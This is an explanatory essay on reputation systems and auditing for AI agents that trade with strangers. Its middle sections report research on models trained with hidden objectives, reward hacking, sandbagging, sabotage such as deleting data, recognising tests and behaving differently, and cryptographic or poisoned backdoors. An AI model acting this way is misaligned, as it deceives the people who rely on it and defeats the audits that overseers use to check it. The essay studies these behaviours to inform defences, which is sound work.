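# Reputation systems for AI agents: the cost of learning whom to trust, and why identities must last

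## Dealing with software agents you do not know

A reputation system collects reports of how a party has behaved and shows them to others deciding whether to deal with that party. Merchants at the medieval fairs of Champagne relied on a version of it. eBay built a digital one in the 1990s so that strangers could buy from each other, and most online marketplaces now have something similar. Researchers and companies want to extend the idea to AI agents because these programs have begun to buy, sell and hire on people's behalf, sometimes dealing with other programs their users know nothing about.

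An AI agent is a system that acts on someone's behalf. Most current agents are built on a large language model, which by itself only turns text into more text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report prepared for the Australian government, describes two kinds of software that developers add to the model. The harness runs the model in a loop. The model plans a step towards the goal, the harness carries it out, for example by sending a message or running some code, and the model then receives the outcome and plans the next step. The scaffold gives the model tools and a memory. Because the model receives the outcome of each step, an agent can try another approach when one fails.

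People can give an agent very general instructions. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives the example of an order to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting from $100,000. No agent could do this without making deals with others. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and gains from what it does, and the counterparty is the other side of a deal. The distinction between agent and operator matters because the agent does the work, but the operator gets the money and the blame. Reid and colleagues point out that when a program causes harm, the question under current law is which person or organisation is responsible.

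### How agents meet and pay

Three open standards now cover the main steps of a deal between agents. Under A2A (Agent2Agent), an agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and delegate tasks (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). MCP (the Model Context Protocol), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, has become the standard way to connect agents to outside tools, data and applications, according to McCaffrey's *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026). x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase contributed to the Linux Foundation (2026), builds payment into ordinary web requests, so one program can pay another by card or in stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency.

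Software agents still rarely deal with strangers. The Agentic AI Foundation says more than 150 organisations support the A2A standard and reports that it is used in supply chains, finance and mobile phones. In its most detailed example, Huawei's phone assistant uses A2A to pass tasks to apps on Huawei's own platform, so the parties already know each other. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that in mid-2026 companies seldom connected agents to one another deliberately. Most public-facing agents had narrow jobs and strict guardrails.

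Consumers and experimenters have gone further, letting agents deal with parties they do not know. OpenClaw, a free agent framework released in January 2026, lets people send agents onto the open web to check in to flights or argue with customer-service systems, with no list of approved counterparties. In the AI Village, a long-running experiment by the organisation Sage, agents set up a public page through which outside agents could contact them, and entered themselves in registries where other agents look for partners. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect many more such deals, made too fast for humans to supervise each one. In one of their scenarios, a robot offers to pay a second robot for a nearby task, and the second pays a third agent, also a stranger, for information on whether the price is fair.

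An organisation that runs every agent knows them all directly. When several organisations share a platform, the platform can vouch for its members. No one does this on the open internet. Identity registries and reputation services might, but Reid and colleagues consider them largely immature.

### What the buyer's agent cannot see

Suppose a grocery chain's purchasing agent needs a forecast of next quarter's sales. It finds a data-analysis agent that it has never used, run by an operator it has never heard of, at a price of $60 payable in advance. A sound forecast would be worth $100 to the chain and cost the other operator $20 in computing, so each side would gain $40. If the data-analysis agent instead returns plausible filler at no cost, its operator keeps the full $60 and the chain loses $60. With no other information, the chain should buy only if it puts the chance of good work above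 60 per cent, the point at which its expected gain equals its expected loss. If a bad forecast would also cost the chain $240 in spoiled food, that threshold rises to about 88 per cent.

The agent card is of limited help because the operator writes the description. A2A has supported signed cards since March 2026, but a signature only lets the chain confirm who published the card. Knowing the name of the underlying model would not help much either. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) draws on *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agent products, to show that most run on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini). Many products therefore share a model and differ in the instructions, tools and memory their operators have added.

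Hidden characteristics are facts about the data-analysis agent that the chain would like to know and that are already true when the two sides meet. The agent may be poor at statistics. It may also have a hidden objective, which is a goal that nobody has disclosed to the counterparty and that the counterparty cannot readily observe. For example, it may lean towards high forecasts for certain brands because a drinks company pays its operator. Hidden actions come later, once the agent has the money and the data. It could run the analysis on a tenth of the records to save computing, or keep a copy of the records for its operator to sell to a rival chain.

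Economists drew this distinction long before there were AI agents. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008), in *Seller Reputation*, a survey of the theory, illustrate it with a company that hires consultants. The company may not know how skilled the consultants are, and that alone can keep it from offering a high enough fee to hire them, even though both sides would gain. Even if careful screening solves that problem, the company still cannot watch them work, and may call the deal off for fear that they will slack. The grocery chain faces the same two problems. A trial job might reveal the data-analysis agent's skill, at some cost, but not how much effort the agent will make once the real fee has been paid.

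A contract to pay only for proper work would be hard for the chain to enforce, because someone would have to establish afterwards whether the work was proper. A forecast may miss because the analysis was careless or because the summer was wet, and a $60 dispute is too small to take to court.

Both problems are somewhat different with software, because a consultant usually has some idea of their own abilities and intentions, while the operator of an agent may not know what the agent is like. Hadfield and Koh compare training models to writing a contract. The designer cannot specify every case in advance, so "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They cite an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure computer code also suggested that a user who had complained about their spouse hire an assassin. An honest operator could therefore answer all the chain's questions and still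 leave out something important that it did not know about the agent.

A software agent's actions can stay hidden even though a computer can log every step it takes, because the log belongs to the operator. Under A2A, messages between two agents follow a set structure and both sides can inspect them, but Hu and colleagues note that the standard deliberately keeps each agent's internal working private. The chain therefore sees only the records it sends and the forecast it gets back.

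### From one job to the next

When contracts are unavailable or too costly, buyers decide whether to trade based on what they believe about the seller. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis call those beliefs the seller's reputation. In writing about agents, the word more often means the record of past conduct on which those beliefs are based. This record is attached to an identity, and others use it to decide whether to deal with the agent.

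Hu and colleagues describe a reputation mechanism as both an informational device and a sanctioning institution. The information mainly helps buyers judge hidden characteristics. If a data-analysis agent has produced forty bad forecasts, it is probably bad at forecasting, whatever its operator intended. The sanction influences hidden actions, because an operator who expects a bad rating to drive customers away has a reason not to cut corners. Buyers can seldom tell incompetence from cheating, and they avoid the agent either way.

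Suppose the chain takes the risk and buys the forecast. The data-analysis agent delivers it, and three months later the chain compares it with actual sales. The chain's purchasing agent then files a rating, which is one party's recorded judgement of a transaction. A marketplace or public registry stores the rating under the data-analysis agent's name and combines it with other customers' ratings. The next buyer, perhaps a chain of pharmacies, looks up that name.

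The reputation the pharmacies find there has two parts: its level, which is how favourable the ratings are, and its maturity, which is how much evidence supports them. An average of 4.8 out of 5 from six customers should count for less than the same average from six thousand. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), an economic model of agent markets, treats the two separately. In the model, an agent's volume of business never falls, and generally grows, as either its level or its maturity increases. The paper therefore treats reputation as a form of capital, which has value today because of the income it will bring in the future.

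So the pharmacies hire the data-analysis agent or pass it over, which raises or lowers its operator's earnings. A platform can add to the penalty, as Uber does by removing drivers whose rating falls below a threshold. A good record can also let the operator charge more, as established eBay sellers do. The operator then decides how to run the agent on the next job, and the process repeats.

The loop can be weak at any of these points. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis find that its strength depends on how uncertain buyers initially are about the seller, how fast they learn from outcomes, how much the seller values future business and how strongly demand responds to reputation. Learning is slow in the example because nobody can grade the forecast for three months, and an agent working at machine speed could serve thousands of customers in that time.

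Hu and colleagues argue that reputation cannot discipline language-model agents, because a model's internal settings stay fixed while it is in use and a bad rating does not change them. This is a good reason not to expect the agent itself to improve after a bad rating, but the argument is weaker for its operator, who loses revenue and can replace the model or rewrite its instructions. Hu and colleagues doubt that pressure on operators will keep working either, because they expect it to become harder to identify who is responsible for an agent. Whether reputation works therefore depends largely on whether the record stays tied to someone whom a bad rating can hurt.

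### Name, record and conduct

It is hard for a human tradesman to escape his record. A plumber who has flooded three kitchens on the same street can change his business name, but the neighbours will still recognise his face. An agent's name, its record and the conduct behind the name can change independently of one another, whereas the plumber's mostly stay linked.

An agent's name is whatever others use to recognise it, such as a web address, an account or a digital wallet. The name can outlast the agent's record. If the marketplace that held a data-analysis agent's ratings closes down, the agent keeps its address but loses its record, good or bad.

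An agent's conduct can also change while its name and record stay the same. Hu and colleagues distinguish the container, to which ratings attach, from the configuration, which determines behaviour. The configuration includes the model, instructions, tools and memory, and an operator can replace any of these overnight. The pharmacies would then be reading six thousand ratings, under the same name, of a system that no longer exists.

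An operator can also move the same software, with the same habits, to a new address and leave its old ratings where new customers won't think to look. Gatta and colleagues observe that conventional platforms tie people to their accounts by requiring verified payment details or business credentials, and by excluding those who misbehave. Switching identities is easier on open blockchain networks, where anyone can create a new one at little cost and the public history of the old one may not identify the person behind it.

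To support reputation, a persistent identity must therefore keep the same name and stay attached to the same responsible party, and abandoning it must leave that party worse off. Without such identities, two basic abuses are possible. In an identity reset, also called whitewashing, an operator drops a name with a damaged record and returns under a new one. An operator can also secretly control many names, called Sybil identities, and use them, for instance, to pose as customers and give its own data-analysis agent glowing reviews.

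## What it costs to find out what another agent is like

The grocery chain can lower its risk by learning more about the data-analysis agent before paying it. The money, computing and time the chain spends on this are its discovery cost. This includes searching for agents that sell forecasts and asking what they charge. The chain can then inspect a candidate by reading its agent card and checking any credentials listed there. It can also test the agent, for example by supplying old sales records and asking for a forecast of a quarter whose results it already knows. A more thorough check is an audit, in which specialists look for hidden objectives by questioning the agent at length and sometimes studying the model's internal workings.

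The economist George Stigler argued in 1961 that a buyer should keep asking for prices until the expected saving from one more quote is no greater than the cost of getting it. Quality is harder to compare than price. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge before they buy, from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and colleagues, gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after using them. For example, a driver whose car runs well after a repair still cannot tell whether the mechanic replaced a part that was fine.

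A forecast is a bit of each. The chain can see the price and delivery time before it buys, and three months later it will learn how accurate the forecast was. It may never learn whether the agent skewed the figures in favour of a drinks company's brands. Inspection is enough to check the price, and a trial job gives some idea of accuracy, but only an audit has much chance of uncovering the skew. Even an audit of the model will not show what the operator does with the chain's sales records.

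### Why careful sellers leave

When buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad ones, the good sellers suffer too. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained why using the example of used cars, where a lemon is a bad car. Sellers know more about their cars than buyers do, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car, and the owners of the best cars decide not to sell. This lowers the average quality of the cars for sale, so buyers reduce their offers, and more owners of decent cars withdraw them.

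The same could happen with forecasts. Suppose a third of agents are careful and produce forecasts worth $100 at a cost of $70. Another third produce ordinary forecasts worth $60 at a cost of $35. The rest return filler, which is worth nothing and costs nothing. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, about $53, which doesn't cover the careful agents' costs. Once they leave, the average falls to $30, which is less than the ordinary agents' costs, so they leave too. Only filler remains, and the careful and ordinary forecasts go unsold even though both were worth more than they cost to produce.

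Markets often survive with some bad sellers in them. If a sound forecast costs only $20 to produce, its seller can accept a much lower price and stay in the market. How far the market shrinks depends on how much the bad sellers lower average quality, how thin the good sellers' margins are, and how much buyers must pay to tell good sellers from bad ones.

### When a check is worth its price

Suppose a buyer gains $10 from a deal with an honest agent and loses L = $100 in a deal with a malicious one. The share of agents that are malicious, m, is 5 per cent. A buyer who trades without checking agents first gains $10 in 95 deals out of 100 and loses $100 in the other five, for an average gain of $4.50 a deal.

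Now suppose the buyer can run a test that costs c and catches a malicious agent with probability d, here 80 per cent. The buyer refuses to deal with any agent the test catches, so its expected loss to malicious agents falls from $5 a deal to $1. The saving is m × d × L, or $4. The buyer should therefore test only if

c < m × d × L.

If the test cost $6, the buyer would net $2.50 a deal, less than it would without testing. A sensible buyer therefore skips the test and loses $100 on one deal in twenty, and malicious agents keep making money.

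The rule assumes that a buyer who does not test will go ahead with the deal. Once more than one agent in eleven is malicious, an untested deal loses money on average, so the alternative to testing is to walk away. The table varies only the malicious share.

| Malicious share | Average result of a blind deal | Average result after a free test | Most the buyer would pay for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
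| 1% | $8.90 | $9.70 | $0.80 |
| 5% | $4.50 | $8.50 | $4.00 |
| 9% | $0.10 | $7.30 | $7.20 |
| 20% | −$12.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| 40% | −$34.00 | −$2.00 | nothing |

This test is never worth more than about $7.27 on a single deal, however common malicious agents become. When malicious agents make up more than a third of the market, the buyer should not deal even if the test is free, because too many of them pass it.

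Real tests also reject some honest agents. If this test rejected a tenth of them, the buyer would forgo about $0.95 in gains per deal, and the test would be worth $3.05 instead of $4. Testing also wouldn't eliminate malicious agents, because buyers stop testing when such agents become rare, and cheating then becomes profitable again. With a $2 test, buyers stop when the malicious share drops below 2.5 per cent.

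A $40 test that saves the buyer $4 per deal pays off only if the result stays valid for more than ten deals, so the agent's identity has to last that long. If the operator drops the name or replaces the model after five deals, the buyer has spent $40 to save $20. If there is a one-in-eight chance after each deal that the agent will change or disappear, the result lasts eight deals on average, which is still too few.

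The ten-deal figure also holds only if the risk is the same in every deal, which is often not true for a single buyer. A buyer who notices that an agent has cheated will not come back, so it loses $100 only once, and the test saves it about $4 in total, however many deals it had planned. The $40 test is worth its price when the buyer cannot see the harm, as with a credence good, or when more than ten buyers rely on one result, which is the idea behind ratings.

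### Asking is cheap, but agents ask few sellers

Economists call the expense of finding a partner, agreeing terms and making sure the other side keeps to them transaction costs. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that AI agents could reduce these costs dramatically, because software may be able to learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very little cost. For example, an agent looking for a contractor could compare thousands and read every review, while a person might ring only three. Hadfield and Koh also expect personal shopping agents to make trade easier, and Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI "is collapsing" transaction costs.

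*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in a simulated market where language-model agents shopped for up to 100 customers among 300 businesses, each with its own agent. A customer might want a particular dish and outdoor seating, and the shopping agent had to find the restaurant that offered both at the lowest price. It could search, send messages, receive proposals and pay. When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. Results were worse when the agents ran their own searches, although the stronger models still did better than a rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right menu.

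The researchers then lengthened the list of search results from three businesses to a hundred. Customers' total gains fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4, even though a buyer should be able to ignore extra options. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however long the list. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses was not linked to better purchases.

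Part of the trouble was that agents accepted the first proposal they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and almost never chose the third. This gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Under Stigler's rule, a buyer should collect many quotes when each additional one costs almost nothing. These agents usually stopped at one, so a business would gain more by replying faster than by cooking better food.

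Bansal and colleagues also added false credentials to some descriptions, such as a Michelin listing or an award nomination. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but GPT-4o and two smaller open models paid more to businesses that made such claims. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well compare offers more carefully. The simulated market also kept no record of past dealings, so customers could not learn that a restaurant had lied to an earlier customer.

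### Audits for hidden objectives

An undisclosed objective is much harder to find than a price. In 2025 Anthropic held a blind audit to test whether experts could find one. Researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and conceal it, then gave it to four teams that did not know the goal. The goal was a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing what the score is supposed to measure. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), a team with the model's training data and weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) uncovered the goal. The team that failed could only send the model messages through an API, the kind of interface ordinary customers use.

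The grocery chain has no more access than the team that failed. Outside researchers often have the same limited access, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out, while a developer's own staff may be able to examine everything.

One team's failure is weak evidence that access matters, but Goyal and colleagues measured the effect of access more systematically. They trained small neural networks to detect lies told by four open language models. With 3,000 replies but no access to the model's internal activity, the detector scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With access to one layer of that activity, it scored 0.92 using only 100 replies and 0.98 using all 3,000. More data could therefore make up for some of the missing access. The detectors were far less reliable on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. Even those with the most data and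 full access averaged only 0.67 on unfamiliar kinds, compared with 0.99 on the kind they had trained on. A buyer seldom knows in advance which kind to look for.

An operator might also give an auditor answers that don't come from the system it sells. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with small yes-or-no classifiers whose developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different question. An auditor that saw only the final answers did no better than guessing, however many questions it asked.

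Human audits are slow, and a team cannot repeat one once it knows what the model was hiding. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore had an AI auditor examine 56 models. They had trained each model to have one of 14 behaviours, such as subtly promoting itself or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit to it. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. With the best tool, in which a second model wrote many fragments of plain text for the audited model to continue, it succeeded in 58 per cent.

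The success rate depended heavily on how a model had been trained. The easiest models to audit had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had undergone the weaker form of training against confession. The auditor succeeded with these 51.3 per cent of the time, averaged across tools. The hardest had learned from example conversations and had undergone the stronger form. The average for these was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on plain questioning by more than 2.1 percentage points. A malicious operator would presumably choose the training that made an agent harder to audit.

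Tools that read the model's internal activity did worse than the best questioning tools, which does not quite fit the findings of the 2025 audit. The auditor's weaknesses may explain some of this, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often had useful evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model, and a stronger one might do better. But the benchmark is generous to the auditor. It allows ten guesses, and because every model has a planted behaviour, it does not measure how often an auditor would accuse an honest agent.

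False accusations were a serious problem for the human auditors in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately performed below their ability in tests. It also gave models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. The auditing team spent 160 person-hours on the five models and classified one correctly. It missed one of the sandbaggers and accused all three honest models, so a buyer who acted on these results would have turned away every honest seller. After another 80 hours, when it was allowed to retrain the models, the team classified two correctly.

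Catching models that don't try to hide takes far less work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, but did not train them to evade an audit. They mixed these with two harmless models. A researcher who does such audits for Anthropic correctly identified which of the five were saboteurs within two hours, using thousands of test conversations that an AI agent had already run.

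At an assumed $100 an hour, that audit cost $40 in human time per model, and the sandbagging audit cost $4,800. If each deal with an audited agent saves the buyer $4, as in the earlier example, the cheaper audit pays for itself after ten deals. The sandbagging audit would need 1,200 deals even if it caught 80 per cent of malicious agents, which it did not. The two audits looked for different things, so the difference in cost is only a rough guide to how much concealment adds.

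### Agents that recognise a test

A test is informative only if the agent behaves as it would on a real job. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined distinguish internally between test prompts and prompts from ordinary use. A simple detector reading their internal activity could tell the two apart with a score above 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

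A model's unprompted remarks are a poor guide to whether it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, which asked two Claude models after each interaction whether it had been a test. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent of tests, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3 per cent of cases, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. Anyone relying on unprompted remarks would have thought the newer model was less aware of tests, when it was much better at spotting them.

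Recognising a test matters only if the agent then behaves differently, and there is some evidence that models do. The same paper cites an experiment in which researchers changed how often a model acted covertly by adding reasoning about evaluation to its written thoughts or removing it. If a malicious agent recognised half of all tests and behaved well in those, the catch rate in the earlier example would fall from 80 to 40 per cent, and the test would be worth $2 instead of $4. The grocery chain could disguise its test as a normal order, but it would then have to pay the full $60 for the job as well as the cost of grading it.

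### Backdoors that no test can find

Buyers have practically no chance of catching some hidden behaviour, however much they spend on testing. A backdoor is a mechanism that changes a model's answer when the input contains a secret signal. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can plant one that no feasible test will reveal. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on every check the bank runs, but the company can sell applicants a tiny change to their details, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

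Their first method works on any classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into categories. It relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a component that changes the model's answer if the input contains a hidden valid signature, and otherwise the model responds as usual. To find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, a tester would have to forge a signature, which signature schemes are designed to make infeasible. This defeats a tester who can only send queries, but someone with access to the code might notice the extra component.

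In the second method, the trainer uses the agreed training procedure and the agreed data, and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure needs. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even with full access to the weights and training data, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers assume. The proof covers two simple types of model, not the large language models behind most agents.

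Attackers often plant backdoors by poisoning, which means adding examples with false labels to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) narrows the danger further by proving that a backdoor planted only through such labels cannot have this kind of protection. If the training procedure can learn the secret signal from a set of labelled examples, a defender with equally many examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. The proof does not cover the 2022 methods, because in those the trainer interferes with the random numbers or the model itself. The defender also needs full access to the model and a supply of inputs known to set off the backdoor, and the grocery chain has neither.

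A buyer can reduce the risk without finding the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss making the trainer prove that it ran the procedure correctly, using random numbers it did not choose, but producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The buyer can also add noise to each input to try to destroy the signal that triggers the backdoor, but this fails if the attacker knows what noise to expect. Without such protection, the buyer has to judge the people who trained the model and what they would lose if somebody discovered a backdoor.

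### Whether AI makes checking cheaper

AI gives buyers more to check, but it also gives them better tools for checking. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) studied 71 people as they tried to provoke failures in generative AI. Without AI assistance, 11 of their 248 attempts succeeded (about 4%). With it, 51 of 310 did (about 16%). The average number of failure types rose only from 2.4 to 2.6, so the assistance mainly helped people find more failures of the kinds that unaided auditors could already find.

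AI can also run whole audits. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an AI auditor the model from Anthropic's blind audit, along with tools for studying the model's internal activity and searching its training data. A single run found the hidden goal 13 per cent of the time. When a run failed, it was often because the auditor settled too early on a wrong idea. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42 per cent. This is progress, because computing time is easier to buy than expert time, but people are still needed. In Treutlein and colleagues' audit, the AI agent's report exposed only one of the three saboteurs, and the researcher found the other two by reading the most suspicious conversations.

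Sellers and malicious operators can use the same technology as buyers. Shahidi and colleagues expect that some sellers will respond to capable shopping agents by making their prices harder to compare, and that fake identities will become harder to detect. Cheaper tools lower the cost of a test, but they can also help an operator train its agent to pass, and they make malicious agents cheaper to produce. If the malicious share in the earlier example doubled to 10 per cent and the catch rate halved to 40 per cent, the buyer would make $3 a deal even with a free test, less than the $4.50 it made at the start by trading without testing.

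## How ratings turn past dealings into a shared warning

A buyer who loses $100 to a malicious agent learns something that could save the next buyer from the same loss. The first buyer has already tested the agent by dealing with it, so sharing the result takes very little effort. Whether the warning reaches the next buyer depends on who files ratings, how the platform combines them, what it displays and whether buyers look at it.

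### Getting people to report, and to report honestly

After an eBay auction, the buyer and seller can each give the other a positive, neutral or negative rating and add a line of comment. Buyers gain nothing from this, yet about half do it. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, attribute this to courtesy, since leaving a positive rating takes little more effort than saying thank you. Software doesn't act out of courtesy, so a purchasing agent files ratings only if its operator has set it up to, and the operator may prefer not to.

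The grocery chain, for instance, has reason to keep quiet about the data-analysis agent, because an honest rating would help rival chains find a good supplier or avoid a bad one. Jurca and Faltings (2007), in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, point out that buyers may treat what they have learned as a private asset and some have outside reasons to lie. A reputation system therefore has to make honest reporting worthwhile.

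One method is to pay each rater according to how their report compares with another customer's. Suppose half of all data-analysis agents are good and give bad forecasts 10 per cent of the time, and the other half are poor and give them 60 per cent of the time. A registry pays the chain $1 if its report matches that of another customer of the same agent. If the chain received a bad forecast, the agent is probably poor, and there is a 53 per cent chance that the other customer received a bad forecast too. The chain would then earn 53 cents on average by telling the truth and 47 by lying. After a good forecast, it would earn 75 cents on average by telling the truth and 25 by lying.

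This works only if the other customers are honest. If they praise every seller, the chain does best by praising them too. Paying the same for a match on "good" as for a match on "bad" also fails when bad service is rare, because even a cheated buyer then expects the next customer to be satisfied. The registry would have to pay more for a match on "bad".

The problem is harder when a seller treats customers differently. Jurca and Faltings contrast a web service, which runs the same program for everyone, with a barber, who decides how much care to take with each shave. If an operator cheats one customer in fifty, that customer's experience reveals little about what the others will report, so comparing reports no longer rewards honest ones.

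For sellers of this kind, Jurca and Faltings propose first asking the seller whether the job succeeded. A seller who admits that it went wrong refunds the buyer. If the seller claims success, the system records the buyer's report. A complaint then damages the seller's reputation, but the buyer also pays a small fine, which makes false complaints less attractive. The seller has a reason to be honest because a cheated buyer can leave for a competitor who charges more but is completely reliable.

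The model has an equilibrium in which sellers always make an effort and admit failures. It also has equilibria in which buyers without good alternatives tolerate some cheating and avoid the fine by not reporting it. Buyers can limit the cheating by complaining every time, whatever the fine, until the seller learns to expect complaints. These results require buyers who come back and can tell good service from bad with certainty. A chain that wants a single forecast, and can't tell whether a bad one came from careless work or a wet summer, meets neither condition.

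### From ratings to a score

The simplest score subtracts negative ratings from positive ones, as eBay's did. In *Reputation*, Dingledine, Freedman and colleagues show that this can mislead. If a seller cheats one customer in four, the seller's score still keeps rising. After 100 sales it is 50, while an honest seller with ten sales has only 10.

A more useful score estimates the chance that the next deal will go well. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, take the number of good outcomes, r, and bad outcomes, s, and calculate

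score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

In the beta reputation system, a new agent starts with a score of 0.5, as if it already had one good deal and one bad one. The system is named after the beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible success rate is, given the agent's record. A longer perfect record earns a higher score. Six good deals out of six give 0.875, and six thousand out of six thousand give 0.9998.

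An exponentially weighted average gives more weight to recent deals. After each deal,

new score = (1 − w) × old score + w × latest outcome,

where the outcome is 1 if the deal went well and 0 if it did not. With w = 0.2, the latest deal makes up a fifth of the score, the one before it 16 per cent, and so on. The table follows both scores through a short history that ends in a betrayal, and then through a longer one.

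| The agent's record | Beta score | Weighted average (w = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| No deals | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 good | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 4 good | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 8 good | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8 good, then 1 betrayal | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 98 good | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 98 good, then 1 betrayal | 0.98 | 0.80 |

After 98 good deals, one betrayal barely lowers the beta score. The grocery chain was willing to buy a forecast if it thought the chance of good work was above 60 per cent. If the chain relied on the beta score, the agent could deliver 65 bad forecasts in a row before the score fell below that level, while the weighted average would fall below it after three.

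The slow reaction is correct if the agent has a fixed failure rate, since one failure in 99 deals is weak evidence against the agent. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, stress that the beta score assumes a fixed rate. That assumption no longer holds when an operator starts cheating.

Jøsang and Ismail account for changes in behaviour by adding a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1. Before adding each new outcome, the system multiplies its counts of good and bad outcomes by λ. They plot the score of an agent that has 25 good deals followed by 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, the score falls to 0.5 only after all 25 bad deals, but with λ = 0.9 it falls below 0.5 after seven.

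Forgetting also discards evidence in an honest agent's favour. ElSalamouny and colleagues prove that this limits how certain the score can ever be. The weights of all past deals add up to at most 1/(1 − λ), so with λ = 0.8 an agent with thousands of deals has the equivalent of five, and even a flawless agent cannot score above 0.86. If a bad forecast would also spoil $240 of food, the chain needs a chance of good work above 88 per cent, so it would never hire anyone based on this score. ElSalamouny and colleagues found no established method for choosing λ.

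Forgetting old ratings faster doesn't protect the first victim. According to Dingledine and colleagues, a group of eBay sellers in mid-2000 behaved well until their ratings were high enough for expensive deals, then auctioned high-priced items, collected the money and disappeared. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to ratings from more valuable transactions, so that a seller can't build a reputation on trivial ones. If an agent completes 98 sales at $1 each and then cheats on a $1,000 sale, its beta score falls to 0.09 with this weighting, compared with 0.98 without it. But the score was 0.99 under either method just before that sale, so the buyer would have had no warning.

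### Whose ratings count

A system can also give more weight to raters who have good reputations. In Jøsang and Ismail's formula, a favourable report counts almost in full if the rater has a thousand good ratings and no bad ones, and for half if the rater has three good ratings and no bad ones. With three good and three bad, it counts for 0.29. A report from a rater with no record counts for nothing, which protects against throwaway accounts but also means that a newcomer's report of being cheated has no effect.

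This raises the question of how much to trust each rater. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, answer it by calculating everyone's standing at once. They designed EigenTrust for file-sharing networks, where peers download files from each other and some supply fakes. Each peer scores the others by counting the good downloads it got from them and subtracting the bad ones. It then replaces negative scores with zero and scales the results to add up to 1, which divides one unit of trust among the peers it has dealt with.

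The system passes standing along these links. If a peer holds 6 per cent of the network's standing and trusts two others equally, it contributes 3 percentage points to each. Their new standing determines how much they pass on in the next round, and the calculation repeats until the figures settle. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, this took fewer than ten rounds. In symbols, the standing t of peer i is

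tᵢ = (1 − a) × (c₁ᵢt₁ + c₂ᵢt₂ + … + cₙᵢtₙ) + a × pᵢ,

where c₁ᵢ is the share of its trust that peer 1 gives to peer i. The last term reserves a fraction a of all standing for a few peers that the designers trust from the start. Without it, a group of malicious peers could trap standing among themselves by trusting only each other, a form of forged rating.

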